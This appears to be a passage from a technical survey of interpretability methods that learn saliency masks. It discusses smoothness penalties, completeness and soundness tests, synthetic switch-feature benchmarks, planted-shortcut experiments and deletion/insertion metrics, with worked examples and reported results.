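They don't report how often masks turn adversarial without these safeguards, but they do report a related attack. On 100 correctly classified images, they altered only the 5% of pixels that an explanation method ranked highest, by at most 8 brightness steps out of 255. Depending on the method that chose the pixels, the attack succeeded on 85% to 99% of the images for one transformer, ViT-B/16, and on 57% to 72% for another, DeiT-III-B/16. So tiny patterned changes still fool these models. Adversarial masks are probably somewhat harder to find than these rates suggest, because an attack can move a pixel in either direction, while a mask can only move it towards the replacement value.

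### What the remedies cost

The commonest remedy is a total-variation penalty, which is the roughness term in the usual loss. Dabkowski and Gal define it as

TV(m) = Σ (m_{i,j} − m_{i,j+1})² + Σ (m_{i,j} − m_{i+1,j})²

where i and j are now the row and column of a pixel. The penalty adds up the squared differences between each weight and its neighbours to the right and below. It works well against scattered specks. A solid square of 100 by 100 removed pixels has 400 neighbouring pairs along its edge, so its penalty is 400. If the mask removed the same 10,000 pixels as isolated dots, the penalty would be 40,000.

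Squaring the differences makes the penalty small for faint patterns. In the example with weights of 0.98 and 1, each differing pair adds 0.02², or 0.0004, to the penalty. The image has 99,904 neighbouring pairs, so a perfect checkerboard has a total penalty of only about 40, a tenth of the square's. Fong and Vedaldi raised the differences to the third power, which brings the checkerboard's penalty below 1. With absolute differences, it would be about 2,000, five times the square's. The exponent can therefore determine whether the penalty discourages faint patterns at all, though papers rarely discuss it.

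Low-resolution masks rule out fine patterns directly. Fong and Vedaldi optimised a 28 by 28 mask, enlarged by a factor of eight and blurred, which left 784 free values instead of 50,176. They also randomly shifted the image by up to three pixels during optimisation, so that a pattern that worked only in perfect alignment would fail. But a mask this coarse can't follow a thin pole or the edge of an ear, and Brinner and Zarrieß object that it can't be sharp even where a sharp boundary would be the best explanation.

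They propose smoothness that the optimiser can adjust. Each position i has a strength w_i and a width σ_i, and the weight at position j is

m_j = sigmoid( Σ_i w_i · exp(−d(i, j)² / σ_i) )

where d is the distance between the two positions. An extra term rewards large widths, which spread each strength over its neighbours, but the optimiser can give up some of that reward for a sharp edge. In principle it can do the same for a sharp artifact, if the artifact improves the prediction term enough. For text, Brinner and Zarrieß also add noise and set randomly chosen weights to 0 or 1 at each step, which should disrupt any finely balanced pattern.

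Another approach is to vary the replacement value b_j unpredictably. A pattern depends on x_j − b_j, so a mask tuned to one replacement may fail with the next. Dabkowski and Gal used a blurred copy half the time and a random colour with added noise the other half, and report that this greatly improved their masks. But any replacement can introduce evidence. In their example, a region filled with plain green may look like grass to the classifier and raise the probability of "giraffe". Fong and Vedaldi found that noise and constant colours led to artifacts more easily than blur did, because they create sharp contrasts.

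SEAMS also needs far more computation than a trained explainer. In the setting that Trędowicz and colleagues used for their comparisons, it takes 6,000 passes through the classifier and about 49 seconds per image. They also caution that their masks are sufficient only when combined with the particular mixture of distorted and blurred content that fills the rest of the image.

Penalties and noise are also used when the classifier isn't frozen. In *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, Formby, Wang and Smith (2026) train the explainer and classifier jointly, with a squared total-variation penalty, and replace removed pixels with noise that matches the image's mean and spread. Because the classifier learns from masked images, they may be less likely to mislead it, but with joint training the explainer and classifier could again develop a code.

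### Completeness and soundness

If a method can produce a mask that "explains" the right answer, it may also be able to produce one that "explains" a wrong answer. Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022) devised a test for this in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, based on two terms from logic. A proof system is complete if it can prove every true statement and sound if it can't prove false ones. In their test, the statement is "the model gives label a to input x", and the mask is the proof.

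To judge a proof, they keep the highest-ranked pixels of the mask, turn the rest grey, and record the model's probability for label a. Averaging over every possible number of kept pixels gives a score g. With f(x, a) for the model's probability on the whole image,

completeness = min( max(g, ε₁) / f(x, a), 1 )

soundness = min( max(f(x, a), ε₂) / g, 1 )

The thresholds ε₁ and ε₂ are small numbers that stop negligible probabilities from dominating. Completeness is low if the mask fails to recover a label to which the model assigned high probability. Soundness is low if the mask makes a label much more probable than it was without the mask. Gupta and colleagues take the worst score across labels for each image, then average over images.

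For one photograph, the model gave "desk" a probability of 0.67 and "desktop computer" 0.13. Masks trained with a light total-variation penalty scored g = 0.70 for the desk and 0.29 for the computer. The desk mask was fully complete, but the computer mask more than doubled its label's probability, so its soundness was 0.44. With a penalty ten times heavier, the scores were 0.65 and 0.15. The desk mask's completeness fell to 0.97, and the computer mask's soundness rose to about 0.9.

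Their own masks come from optimising on one image and one label at a time. Pixels from a randomly chosen training image fill the removed area, and the fill changes throughout the optimisation. On ImageNet, with a frozen ResNet-18 and only the model's two most probable labels in the comparison, they found:

| Mask | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|
| Full resolution, no total-variation penalty | 0.97 | 0.19 |
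| Full resolution, with penalty | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| 56 by 56, enlarged, no penalty | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| 56 by 56, enlarged, with penalty | 0.71 | 0.75 |

Researchers had adopted smoothing tricks mainly because they made the masks look better, but the tricks also made it much harder to justify a second label. Gupta and colleagues describe the loss of completeness as slight, but a fall from 0.97 to 0.71 seems larger than that. The masks in the first row used random replacement images and were still the least sound, which suggests that random images are not enough on their own. They did help when combined with smoothing. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, they raised completeness from 0.64 to 0.84 and soundness from 0.76 to 0.84, compared with grey filling.

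Gupta and colleagues ran a harsher version of the test on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They considered every label, kept between 20% and 60% of the pixels, and set ε₂ to 0.1. Without a penalty, average soundness was 0.10, the lowest value possible with that threshold. So for nearly every image, some wrong label had a mask that made the model almost certain of that label. The heaviest penalty raised soundness only to 0.19, at a completeness of 0.80. Even with a penalty, one image that the model had correctly classified as a bird with at least 99% confidence had a mask for "frog" with g = 0.71.

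Low soundness can arise even without strange patterns, when a mask keeps only the evidence for the wrong answer. Take the earlier classifier σ(2x₁ + x₂), which gives the input (1.5, −1, 3) a probability of 0.88. The mask (0, 1, 0), with zero as the replacement value, keeps only x₂, and the probability falls to 0.27. Gupta and colleagues prove that smoothness helps here too. They shuffle the features of a linear classifier at random and allow only masks that keep one unbroken stretch. A long enough stretch will almost certainly contain a fair mixture of evidence for and against, so no stretch of that length supports the wrong answer, and one that supports the right answer is easy to find. The necessary length grows in proportion to 1 over the square of the classifier's margin.

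High soundness can also be easy to achieve. A random mask scored 0.69 on Imagenette because it makes no label look convincing. Phang and colleagues' explainer scored 0.84, but it returns the same mask for every label, so it never produces a mask specifically to support a wrong one. When Gupta and colleagues changed their own method to use the same mask for every label, its soundness jumped without any loss of completeness.

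The explainer of Dabkowski and Gal scored 0.82, against 0.60 for Fong and Vedaldi's optimised masks, with nearly the same completeness (0.58 and 0.57). Dabkowski and Gal also trained their explainer to return an empty mask whenever the requested class was a fake one. This probably accounts for some of the difference, so the higher score does not by itself show that a trained network resists adversarial patterns. A fair comparison needs an explainer that produces the best mask it can for every label, and Gupta and colleagues suggest checking this by measuring completeness on the less likely labels as well.

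### Whether an artifact counts as an explanation

Smoothing makes masks sounder but less complete, and some of what it removes may belong in the explanation. Gupta and colleagues argue that "artifact" has no meaning if the aim is to describe the model rather than to please people. A speckled pattern that looks like noise to us may be what the network responds to. If so, a smoothness penalty that replaces the speckles with a neat patch over the dog in an image makes the explanation more plausible but less faithful.

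Fong and Vedaldi had already replied that artifacts do reveal something about a network, but that they want to describe its behaviour under normal operating conditions, where images containing such patterns have a negligible chance of appearing. Knowing that a pattern of faint swirls would make the classifier fail doesn't explain why it recognised the cup.

Two different things can look like speckle in a mask. One is fine detail that was already in the photograph, such as fur or the weave of a basket. The classifier may rely on this detail, and a smoothness penalty can wrongly discard it. The other is a pattern the mask creates by dimming some pixels and not others. That pattern wasn't in the input when the classifier made its prediction, so it can't be a reason for the prediction, however strongly the classifier reacts to it afterwards. Gupta and colleagues seem right about the first kind,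 and Fong and Vedaldi about the second. If someone might tamper with the inputs, the classifier could encounter such patterns in use, so its weakness to them matters for security, though it doesn't explain the original prediction.

Smoothing the mask lowers the score whether it discards real fur or an invented pattern, so a drop in completeness can't distinguish the two. Cropping can distinguish them better. Dabkowski and Gal cut out the smallest rectangle that contains the whole highlighted region, enlarge it, and give it to the classifier with no mask applied. This keeps the fur but removes any pattern made by uneven dimming. However, the rectangle also includes everything between the highlighted pixels, so a mask of a few scattered specks may pass because of pixels outside the mask.

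## Experiments on data where the relevant features are known

Tests on photographs rarely show whether a mask is right, because nobody knows in advance which pixels the classifier relies on. Researchers can avoid this problem by writing the formula that generates the labels from the features. They then know which features matter for each input and can check each explanation against those features.

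### Eleven features and a switch

The L2X and INVASE papers used the same artificial design, and later papers have mostly kept it. Each input has eleven features, x₁ to x₁₁, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The label is 1 with probability

P(y = 1 | x) = 1 / (1 + e^U)

and U comes from one of three formulas:

A: U = x₁x₂

B: U = x₃² + x₄² + x₅² + x₆² − 4

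C: U = −10 sin(0.2x₇) + |x₈| + x₉ + e^(−x₁₀) − 2.4

The datasets Syn1, Syn2 and Syn3 use A, B and C respectively for all inputs. In the other three datasets, x₁₁ is a switch feature. Syn4 uses A when x₁₁ is negative and B otherwise. Syn5 likewise uses A or C, and Syn6 uses B or C. Jethani and colleagues call the last three S1, S2 and S3.

Ellinson and colleagues noticed that formula C as printed in the L2X and INVASE papers differs from the version in their code. The printed formula has sin(2x₇), which oscillates several times over the usual range of x₇, while the code has sin(0.2x₇), which is nearly a straight line over that range and presumably much easier to learn. The results below all use the version in the code.

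Two scores compare the selected features with the correct ones:

true positive rate = relevant features selected / all relevant features

false discovery rate = irrelevant features selected / all features selected

In Syn4, the relevant features of an input with x₁₁ = 0.7 are x₃, x₄, x₅, x₆ and x₁₁. An explainer that selects x₃, x₄, x₅, x₆ and x₈ for this input has a true positive rate of 80% and a false discovery rate of 20%. Researchers average both rates over all inputs. If an explainer returns a weight for every feature, a weight above 0.5 usually counts as a selection.

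### How often joint training loses the switch

Jethani and colleagues trained their explainers on 10,000 inputs and tested them on another 10,000. Besides REAL-X, L2X and INVASE, they included a control called BASE-X, which uses REAL-X's optimisation method but trains the explainer and predictor jointly. Each cell gives the results for Syn4, Syn5 and Syn6 in that order:

| Method | Switch selected (%) | True positive rate (%) | False discovery rate (%) | AUROC |
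|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 100 / 100 / 100 | 98 / 97 / 94 | 11 / 6 / 3 | 0.782 / 0.805 / 0.875 |
| L2X | 24 / 31 / 62 | 79 / 81 / 81 | 22 / 20 / 19 | 0.752 / 0.790 / 0.852 |
| INVASE | 41 / 47 / 38 | 81 / 80 / 86 | 1 / 3 / 1 | 0.803 / 0.806 / 0.886 |
| BASE-X | 35 / 25 / 27 | 85 / 76 / 84 | 1 / 2 / 1 | 0.799 / 0.805 / 0.886 |

AUROC is the probability that the predictor scores a random input with label 1 higher than a random input with label 0, so random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1.

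INVASE has the best or joint-best AUROC on all three datasets, but for more than half the inputs it leaves out the switch, the feature that decides which formula applies. The switch is the one relevant feature it tends to omit. Its false discovery rate is also lower than REAL-X's, and almost everything it highlights is relevant, so its explanations look accurate. Most real datasets only allow methods to be compared by predictive performance, and someone who compared these methods that way would choose INVASE over REAL-X.

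REAL-X differs from INVASE both in how it computes gradients and in how it trains the predictor, and either difference could explain why it keeps the switch more often. BASE-X computes gradients the same way as REAL-X but drops the switch about as often as INVASE does, so the improvement must come from training the predictor separately.

The predictors in the joint methods could not predict so well without information about which formula applies. To find out where that information came from, Jethani and colleagues gave the selected features to an evaluator model, a separate network trained on randomly masked inputs. On Syn4, switching to the evaluator lowered the AUROC from 0.803 to 0.740 for INVASE's selections, but only from 0.782 to 0.774 for REAL-X's. The values of INVASE's selected features apparently did not contain enough information to support its predictions, and the rest came from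 which features were selected.

L2X selected the switch, x₁₁, most often on Syn6. Each formula there uses four features, but the best-predicting version of L2X selected five, and the extra one was often x₁₁.

REAL-X always selects the switch feature, but it also makes more false discoveries, up to 11% on Syn4. Jethani and colleagues attribute the increase to the predictor's training on random selections.

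### Making the code unreadable

Hide&Seek, the method of Ellinson and colleagues, also trains the explainer and predictor jointly, but it replaces removed features with random values from the data instead of a fixed 0. If the explainer removes x₁₁, the predictor receives a value that could easily be real.

Random replacement completely prevents one way of leaking the switch, at least with hard masks. Suppose that on Syn4 the explainer keeps only x₁ and x₂ when x₁₁ is negative, and only x₃ to x₆ otherwise. With zero replacement, the predictor can infer the sign of x₁₁ from which positions are zero. With random replacement, it receives eleven independent normal numbers whatever the sign of x₁₁, and cannot tell which are genuine.

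Another way of leaking now lowers the predictor's accuracy. Suppose the explainer removes x₁₁ whenever it is positive. Half of the replacement values will be negative, so a quarter of all inputs reach the predictor with the wrong sign for x₁₁. A positive value in position 11 always has the correct sign, but a negative value has it only two times out of three. The predictor will often use the wrong formula, so training favors keeping x₁₁.

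Ellinson and colleagues claim that leakage is theoretically impossible in an idealised version of their method, where masks are hard and replacement values come from their correct distribution given the kept features. They argue that masked inputs would then be distributed exactly like real ones. The last example contradicts this. Its features are independent, so a plain random draw already has the correct distribution, yet x₁₁ would be negative in 75% of masked inputs instead of 50%. The proof treats the set of removed features as fixed, but an explainer chooses that set by looking at the input. Ellinson and colleagues raise the same problem with knockoffs, a more elaborate kind of replacement value that they also tried. Random replacement still removes most of the benefit of leaking, which may be enough in practice.

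The true positive rate also depended on how the penalty on mask size increased during training. Averaged over the six datasets, the rate was 98% when the penalty grew with the square of training time, 78% when it grew in direct proportion to time, and 38% when it grew with the square root of time.

Ellinson and colleagues ran each method 20 times and reported medians, again with 10,000 training inputs. Each cell gives Syn4, Syn5 and Syn6:

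| Method | True positive rate (%) | False discovery rate (%) | Switch selected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide&Seek | 99 / 97 / 98 | 4 / 3 / 4 | 100 on each |
| REAL-X | 98 / 88 / 91 | 15 / 9 / 4 | 100 on each |
| INVASE | 90 / 83 / 90 | 4 / 1 / 9 | about 51 overall |
| L2X | 44 / 53 / 53 | 65 / 57 / 47 | about 58 overall |

When they recalculated INVASE's results as if it had selected the switch every time, its true positive rates rose to 99.9%, 99.8% and 99.9%. So missing the switch accounts for the whole gap between INVASE and Hide&Seek, and INVASE finds nearly all the other relevant features.

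INVASE's original scores suggest when it dropped the switch, x₁₁. In Syn4 and Syn5, an input has three relevant features if x₁₁ is negative and five otherwise, so missing x₁₁ lowers the true positive rate to 67% on negative inputs and 80% on non-negative ones. An explainer whose only mistake was to drop x₁₁ on every negative input would average 83%, which is INVASE's score on Syn5. One that dropped it only on every non-negative input would average 90%, which is INVASE's score on Syn4. This pattern resembles the strategy that Ellinson and colleagues constructed for their proof, which removes the switch on one side and keeps it on the other, although medians can hide differences between runs.

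A shortage of data doesn't seem to explain INVASE's errors. With a million training inputs, its true positive rates were practically unchanged, at 90%, 84% and 90%, while L2X's rose sharply, to between 83% and 91%. These were single runs, but they are consistent with INVASE having learned a good solution to the wrong objective and L2X not having learned enough from the smaller training set.

L2X also scored differently in the two papers. On the same three datasets, with 10,000 inputs, it found about 80% of the relevant features for Jethani and colleagues and about 50% for Ellinson and colleagues. The two groups used different networks and had L2X select different numbers of features. Ellinson and colleagues had it select five for every input, so on Syn4 and Syn5 even a perfect ranking would have had a false discovery rate of 20%. Because the settings can change one method's score by 30 percentage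 points, small differences between methods on this benchmark are probably weak evidence that one is better.

### Correlated features and real customers

The task is unusually easy when features are independent, because no feature can substitute for another. Ellinson and colleagues repeated the experiments with every pair of features equally correlated, at levels from 0 to 0.9. Hide&Seek selected the switch for at least 99.4% of inputs at every level, and REAL-X for at least 96.7%. INVASE ranged from 6% to 84%, with no clear pattern at the lower correlation levels. Each figure is the average of three runs, one on each switch dataset, so much of this variation may come from randomness in training.

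A harder test used records of 30,000 credit-card customers. The features were real, but the labels still came from the artificial formulas. Age served as x₁₁, and the other ten features in the formulas were amounts such as monthly bills and payments, many of them highly correlated. Each cell gives the median true positive rate, then the median false discovery rate:

| Label rule | Hide&Seek | INVASE | REAL-X |
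|---|---|---|---|
| Syn1 | 100% / 1% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 22% |
| Syn2 | 67% / 26% | 100% / 0% | 49% / 13% |
| Syn3 | 100% / 0% | 98% / 0% | 63% / 11% |
| Syn4 | 87% / 34% | 58% / 31% | 63% / 35% |
| Syn5 | 96% / 28% | 80% / 28% | 79% / 41% |
| Syn6 | 87% / 39% | 73% / 31% | 48% / 38% |

On the first two rules, Syn1 and Syn2, INVASE selected every relevant feature and no irrelevant ones. Hide&Seek did almost as well on Syn1, but on Syn2 it missed a third of the relevant features, and about a quarter of the features it selected were irrelevant. On the three switch rules, Hide&Seek found the largest share of the relevant features, but between 28% and 39% of the features it selected had nothing to do with the label.

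The trouble on Syn2 may come from the correlation between monthly bills. The paper lists age as the eleventh feature, which suggests that the formulas number the features in the order listed. If so, Syn2 depends on four consecutive monthly bills. One month's bill is usually a good guide to the next, so a predictor can do without one of the four, or use a neighbouring month that isn't in the formula. Random replacement adds another problem because it can put a huge bill between two tiny ones, a combination that hardly any real customer has.

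Predictive performance was again a poor guide to the quality of the explanations. On Syn1, INVASE selected exactly the right features but had a lower AUROC than Hide&Seek (0.601 against 0.664). When the methods predicted whether customers had actually defaulted, a task for which nobody knows the correct features, INVASE and Hide&Seek were nearly tied at 0.771 and 0.770.

In an experiment with 89 extra noise features, INVASE's score on Syn1 depended heavily on the penalty λ. Ellinson and colleagues measured F1, which combines the true positive rate with the share of selected features that are relevant, on a scale from 0 to 100. INVASE scored 0 with λ = 1.2, the value that ordinary tuning by predictive performance would have suggested, and 100 with λ = 0.6. They could tell that 0.6 was better only because they already knew which features were relevant. Hide&Seek also lost most of its advantage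 in this experiment. It scored 66, 77 and 70 on the switch datasets, while INVASE with the better λ scored 63, 75 and 85.

Hide&Seek did better on California housing data, where longitude was a switch with three ranges instead of two. It found 97% of the relevant features, against 84% for INVASE and 79% for REAL-X, but 17% of the features it selected were irrelevant.

### Relevant to the label or used by the model

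A more basic objection applies to all these experiments. The formula shows which inputs predict the label, but not which ones the model uses, as with the polar bears and the snow. In the bills example, suppose a predictor uses June's bill in place of July's and loses almost no accuracy. An explainer that highlights June is then right about the predictor, but the benchmark counts June as a false discovery and July as a miss. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* notes that the correct explanation depends on the model as well as the data, and that for complex models on real tasks it is usually unknown.

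On Syn1, Ellinson and colleagues applied a version of SHAP to a tree-based model and took the two highest-ranked features. SHAP found 64% of the relevant features when the model was trained on 10,000 inputs and 98% when it was trained on a million. The explanation method was the same both times, so SHAP may have correctly shown that the first model relied partly on noise. A low score alone can't show whether SHAP misidentified the features the model used or the model itself used the wrong ones.

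This problem seems serious for false discoveries, because a model trained on limited data will pick up some irrelevant features, and a faithful explanation should include them. It is much less serious for the missing switch, x₁₁. INVASE's predictor could hardly have reached its AUROC without information about which formula applied, and that information must have come from x₁₁, which is independent of every other feature in the basic design. The explainer therefore used x₁₁ but left it out of the explanation.

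### Counting digits with hindsight

One way to answer the objection is to build a model small enough to inspect, as *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* does with a counting task. The model receives a sequence of digits and a query of two digits, such as 8 and 1, and has to decide whether the sequence has more 8s than 1s. The first layer combines each digit with the query. A recurrent network then processes the results one at a time and gives the answer. The model is right more than 99% of the time.

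The first layer handles each digit separately, so it can't count. Its outputs have only two dimensions, and a plot of them shows that digits in the query are cleanly separated from all the others. The first layer must therefore mark the digits that matter, and the recurrent network must count them. A correct explanation should give equal weight to the first layer's output at every 8 and every 1. This standard comes from how the trained network works, not just from the rule behind the labels.

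The sequence 8, 1, 8, 3, 8, 1 has three 8s and two 1s, so the answer to whether it has more 8s than 1s is yes. The smallest subset that preserves this answer is a single 8, because one 8 is more than no 1s. A method that searches for the smallest sufficient subset will return that 8 and discard everything else, including both 1s. But the model could not have determined that one 8 was enough without first counting all the relevant digits. The paper calls this problem hindsight bias, since a feature can be dropped even if the model used it.

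The paper's own method, DiffMask, tries to avoid hindsight by restricting what the explainer can see. The explained model is frozen. A small network reads its internal activations up to a chosen layer and decides which inputs to keep, and a learned vector replaces the rest. Training solves

minimise: number of positions kept

subject to: D( f(x), f(z) ) ≤ margin

where D measures how far the output on the masked input is from the original output. Nobody has to choose the weight of the penalty by hand, because training adjusts the balance between the two goals automatically to keep the output within the margin.

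If the small network receives only the raw digits, it has no information about the query and has to keep every digit. When it receives the first layer's output, it can identify the digits in the query and drops the others. It still can't drop all but one of the 8s, because the model hasn't counted them yet at that layer.

The paper compares each method's weights on the first layer's outputs with the correct, even distribution, using a distance that is 0 for a perfect match and can't exceed about 0.69. DiffMask scored 0.00, and two methods that add noise scored 0.18 and 0.24. An exact search for the smallest subset and integrated gradients both scored 0.27. Integrated gradients adds up the model's sensitivity to each input along a path from a blank input to the real one.

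That is an impressive result on one small model, though the test suits DiffMask particularly well. The correct answer is defined by what the first layer computes, which is what DiffMask is designed to find. The exact search also finds a sufficient input, since a single 8 is enough to preserve the model's answer.

The same thing happens with BERT, a full-sized language model. BERT was asked where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl and found the answer in a short passage. The exact search kept little more than the answer and discarded even the question. The model naturally chooses the answer when that is all it can read, but it could hardly have ignored the question when it had the whole passage. DiffMask kept the question, the verb "practiced" and the names of the other candidate places.

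There is some evidence that training an explainer on many inputs helps prevent hindsight. When DiffMask was optimised separately for each input, its masks became much like those of the exact search. But training on many inputs is probably not sufficient. The paper notes that an earlier method trained a network to produce masks and was still prone to hindsight, because that network could read the model's later layers. An ordinary explainer with its own deep network could likewise count the digits, compute that the answer was yes, and keep one 8.

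### Planting a shortcut first

Most models are too large to inspect like the digit counter, but an experimenter can still control part of what they learn. Before testing any explanations, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (*Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, 2021) planted artificial clues in text and confirmed that the classifiers relied on them.

The experiments used film reviews and online comments, with two invented words, #0 and #1, inserted into some of the texts. In the simplest version, a text containing #0 has label 0 and a text containing #1 has label 1, regardless of its other words. In a second version, #0 and #1 determine the label only if a third invented word is also present. In a third, the text contains both #0 and #1, and whichever comes first determines the label. Adding these examples made each dataset 20% larger. In the two harder versions, one of the invented words was also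 inserted into some ordinary texts without changing their labels, so that a single invented word would not reliably indicate the label.

Two checks established that the classifiers had learned to use the clue. On test texts that all contained the clue, classifiers trained on the mixed data were right at least 99.7% of the time. Classifiers of the same design that had never seen the clue during training were right 50% of the time, which is chance, so the remaining words did not help predict these labels. Bastings and colleagues got very similar results on test texts in which the clue always contradicted the original label.

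Precision was the share of the top-ranked words that belonged to the clue. For BERT, ranking words by the size of the model's gradient gave a precision of at least 0.99 in seven of nine combinations of dataset and clue. For an LSTM, an older type of network, the same method scored around 0.5 in six of the nine. Multiplying the gradient by the input, another common method, found the single-word clue perfectly in the LSTM but scored only 0.35 on one of the two-word clues. In BERT it never scored above 0.59. A good result on one model and one kind of clue therefore did little to predict the result on another, even though the model's reliance on the clue had been confirmed each time.

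The second version of the clue closely resembles a switch feature, because one word decides whether another counts. A method that finds only one of the two words has a precision of 0.5. On the toxic comments, the gradient method had a precision of 0.54 for the LSTM. It typically ranked one word near the top and the other much lower, so finding both meant going down to about the 26th word on average.

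Bastings and colleagues tested gradient methods, integrated gradients and LIME, but no trained explainers. Their procedure would work well for an explainer of a frozen model. Researchers could confirm that the model relies on both words, freeze it, train the explainer, and check whether the mask keeps both. The procedure is harder to apply when the explainer and predictor are trained together, because the new predictor is not the model that passed the checks. The two might also predict perfectly while keeping only one word, if the choice of word conveys the information in the other. Precision would then be 0.5, but accuracy would not reveal the problem.

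The checks cover only texts that contain a planted clue. An invented word that always determines the label is also a much stronger signal than most of what a classifier learns from ordinary language, so an explainer could find every planted word and still miss the weaker signals behind the model's other predictions.

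## Deletion and insertion tests: how they work and what learned masks score

Deletion and insertion tests need no planted clue, so researchers can run them on any model and any input. The tests remove or restore an input's features step by step, in the order the explanation ranks them, and record the model's confidence after each step. If a mask ranks the features that drive a prediction highest, removing them should make confidence fall sharply, and restoring them should quickly raise it again.

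### The two procedures

A deletion test has five steps:

1. Rank the features from the highest mask weight to the lowest.
2. Run the model on the original input and record its confidence in the class it predicts.
3. Swap the highest-ranked remaining feature for its replacement value, run the model again and record its confidence in the same class.
4. Repeat step 3 until no original feature remains.
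5. Plot the confidence against the share of features replaced, and measure the area under the curve. A smaller area is better.

An insertion test goes the other way:

1. Rank the features as before.
2. Replace every feature, and record the model's confidence in the class it predicted for the original input.
3. Restore the highest-ranked missing feature, run the model again and record the confidence.
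4. Repeat step 3 until the original input is complete.
5. Plot the confidence against the share of features restored, and measure the area under the curve. A larger area is better.

With D features, and c_k for the confidence after k steps, the area is

area = (1/D) · Σ (c_{k−1} + c_k) / 2, for k = 1 to D

This is roughly the average confidence over the whole test. For images, testers usually change many pixels per step. Formby and colleagues, for example, change 2% of the pixels in each of 50 steps.

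Take a classifier with three features, f(x) = σ(3x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ − 3), the input (1, 1, 1) and zero as the replacement value. The table shows the confidence as features disappear in two different orders:

| Features removed | Order 1, 2, 3 | Order 3, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.953 | 0.953 |
| One | 0.500 | 0.881 |
| Two | 0.119 | 0.500 |
| All three | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| Area | 0.373 | 0.627 |

The area for the order 1, 2, 3 is (0.953/2 + 0.500 + 0.119 + 0.047/2) / 3 = 0.373. This is the lowest area of the six possible orders, which average 0.500. Because even the best order doesn't reach 0, a deletion score means little without the score of a random order on the same model and inputs. The score also depends on the replacement value, since a different one would change every row except the first.

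An insertion test with the order 1, 2, 3 gives confidences of 0.047, 0.500, 0.881 and 0.953, and an area of 0.627. These are the numbers in the last column, read from bottom to top. In general, restoring features from most to least relevant produces the same masked inputs as removing them from least to most relevant, as long as the replacement values are the same.

### Only the order counts

Suppose one explainer returns the mask (0.9, 0.6, 0.3) for this input and another returns (0.51, 0.50, 0.49). The first mask has the same 3:2:1 proportions as the classifier's coefficients, while the second weights the features almost equally. Both rank the features 1, 2, 3, so both get 0.373 for deletion and 0.627 for insertion.

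When the model is run directly on the masked inputs, its confidence is σ(1.2) = 0.77 with the first mask and σ(0.02) = 0.505 with the second. A deletion or insertion score therefore can't support a claim that one feature matters three times as much as another, or that a feature with a weight of 0.3 matters at all.

Ties are a further problem because the score depends on how they are broken. The hard mask (1, 1, 0) ranks features 1 and 2 equally, and the deletion area is 0.373 or 0.450 depending on which is removed first. A very sparse mask also leaves most of the ranking undetermined. On 100 images, Trędowicz and colleagues compared SEAMS masks after 50 and after 500 optimisation steps. The longer run raised the area for removing the least relevant pixels first from 64.9 to 68.3, on a scale from 0 to 100, but it lowered the model's confidence in the class from 79.6% to 73.1% when they kept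 only the top 10% of pixels. They explain that a sparser mask ranks fewer pixels, which lowers its score when the test keeps a fixed number.

### Variants and related scores

Most-relevant-first deletion is the procedure described above. Least-relevant-first deletion starts from the other end of the ranking, so a larger area is better. This is an insertion test in reverse, so Barkan and colleagues obtain their insertion scores for LTX by blacking out pixels, starting with the least relevant.

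Trędowicz and colleagues use "deletion" for two different tests. Lower is better in one table, while the other table reports a least-relevant-first test where higher is better. They present insertion as a complement to the least-relevant-first test, but both use the same images and the same fill. SEAMS's scores of 68.1 and 64.9 on these two tests for the vision transformer ViT-B/16 are therefore nearly the same measurement and don't count as two separate successes.

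Other tests record when the model's top class changes instead of how its confidence falls. A drop in confidence from 0.99 to 0.51 doesn't affect the result if the class stays on top. Barkan and colleagues call the version that removes the most relevant inputs first POS and the version that removes the least relevant first NEG.

Two further scores, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, judge a chosen set of features S instead of a whole ranking:

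comprehensiveness = f_c(x) − f_c(x without S)

sufficiency = f_c(x) − f_c(S alone)

A good set has high comprehensiveness, because removing it lowers the model's output a lot. It has low sufficiency under this formula, because keeping only the set lowers the output just a little. In the example, features 1 and 2 have a comprehensiveness of 0.953 − 0.119 = 0.83 and a sufficiency of 0.953 − 0.881 = 0.07.

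Papers differ on whether a higher or lower sufficiency score is better. Some researchers, including Trędowicz and colleagues, define sufficiency as the confidence that remains when the model sees only S (0.881 here), so higher is better. *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (Singh, Barsky and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar score called Fid−, for which lower is better. Fid− adds little to an insertion test. On the paper's digit images, Fid− and the insertion score add up to almost exactly 1 for all six methods compared.

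Choosing a bigger set also easily inflates the comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores. If S contains all three features, comprehensiveness rises to 0.91 and sufficiency becomes 0, a perfect score, but the explanation no longer distinguishes any feature from the others.

### What learned masks score

LTX was an early success for trained explainers on vision transformers. Barkan and colleagues tested it on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with two frozen classifiers, ViT-B and the convolutional network ResNet-101. They compared it with six methods for ViT-B and seven for ResNet-101, most of them based on gradients or attention. These are the scores for the predicted class, on a scale from 0 to 100:

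| Test | Better | LTX, ViT-B | Best rival, ViT-B | LTX, ResNet-101 | Best rival, ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEG | Higher | 64.8 | 54.6 | 61.1 | 55.8 |
| POS | Lower | 11.2 | 17.0 | 8.7 | 12.3 |
| Insertion | Higher | 54.4 | 49.0 | 50.5 | 51.5 |
| Deletion | Lower | 11.1 | 14.2 | 9.2 | 12.2 |

LTX won seven of the eight comparisons, most of them clearly. In the eighth, insertion on ResNet-101, five of its seven rivals beat it. Barkan and colleagues suspect that enlarging a 7 by 7 mask to the size of the photograph blurred the ranking of the pixels. That may be part of the reason, but Grad-CAM, which won that comparison, normally starts from an equally coarse map.

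The attention-noise masks of Formby and colleagues come from an explainer trained jointly with its classifier. They ran the tests on the classifier's predictions for 500 random, unmasked ImageNet images. They compared the masks only with Occlusion, which slides a patch over the image and records how much the confidence drops. The masks scored 57.5 for insertion against Occlusion's 57.2, and 16.0 for deletion against Occlusion's 18.7. Without an estimate of uncertainty, the insertion result looks like a tie. Occlusion is better at finding the most important pixels, and the masks overtake it only after about 20% of the pixels have changed. The area under the curve hides this difference, which may matter most to a user who looks only at the brightest part of a mask.

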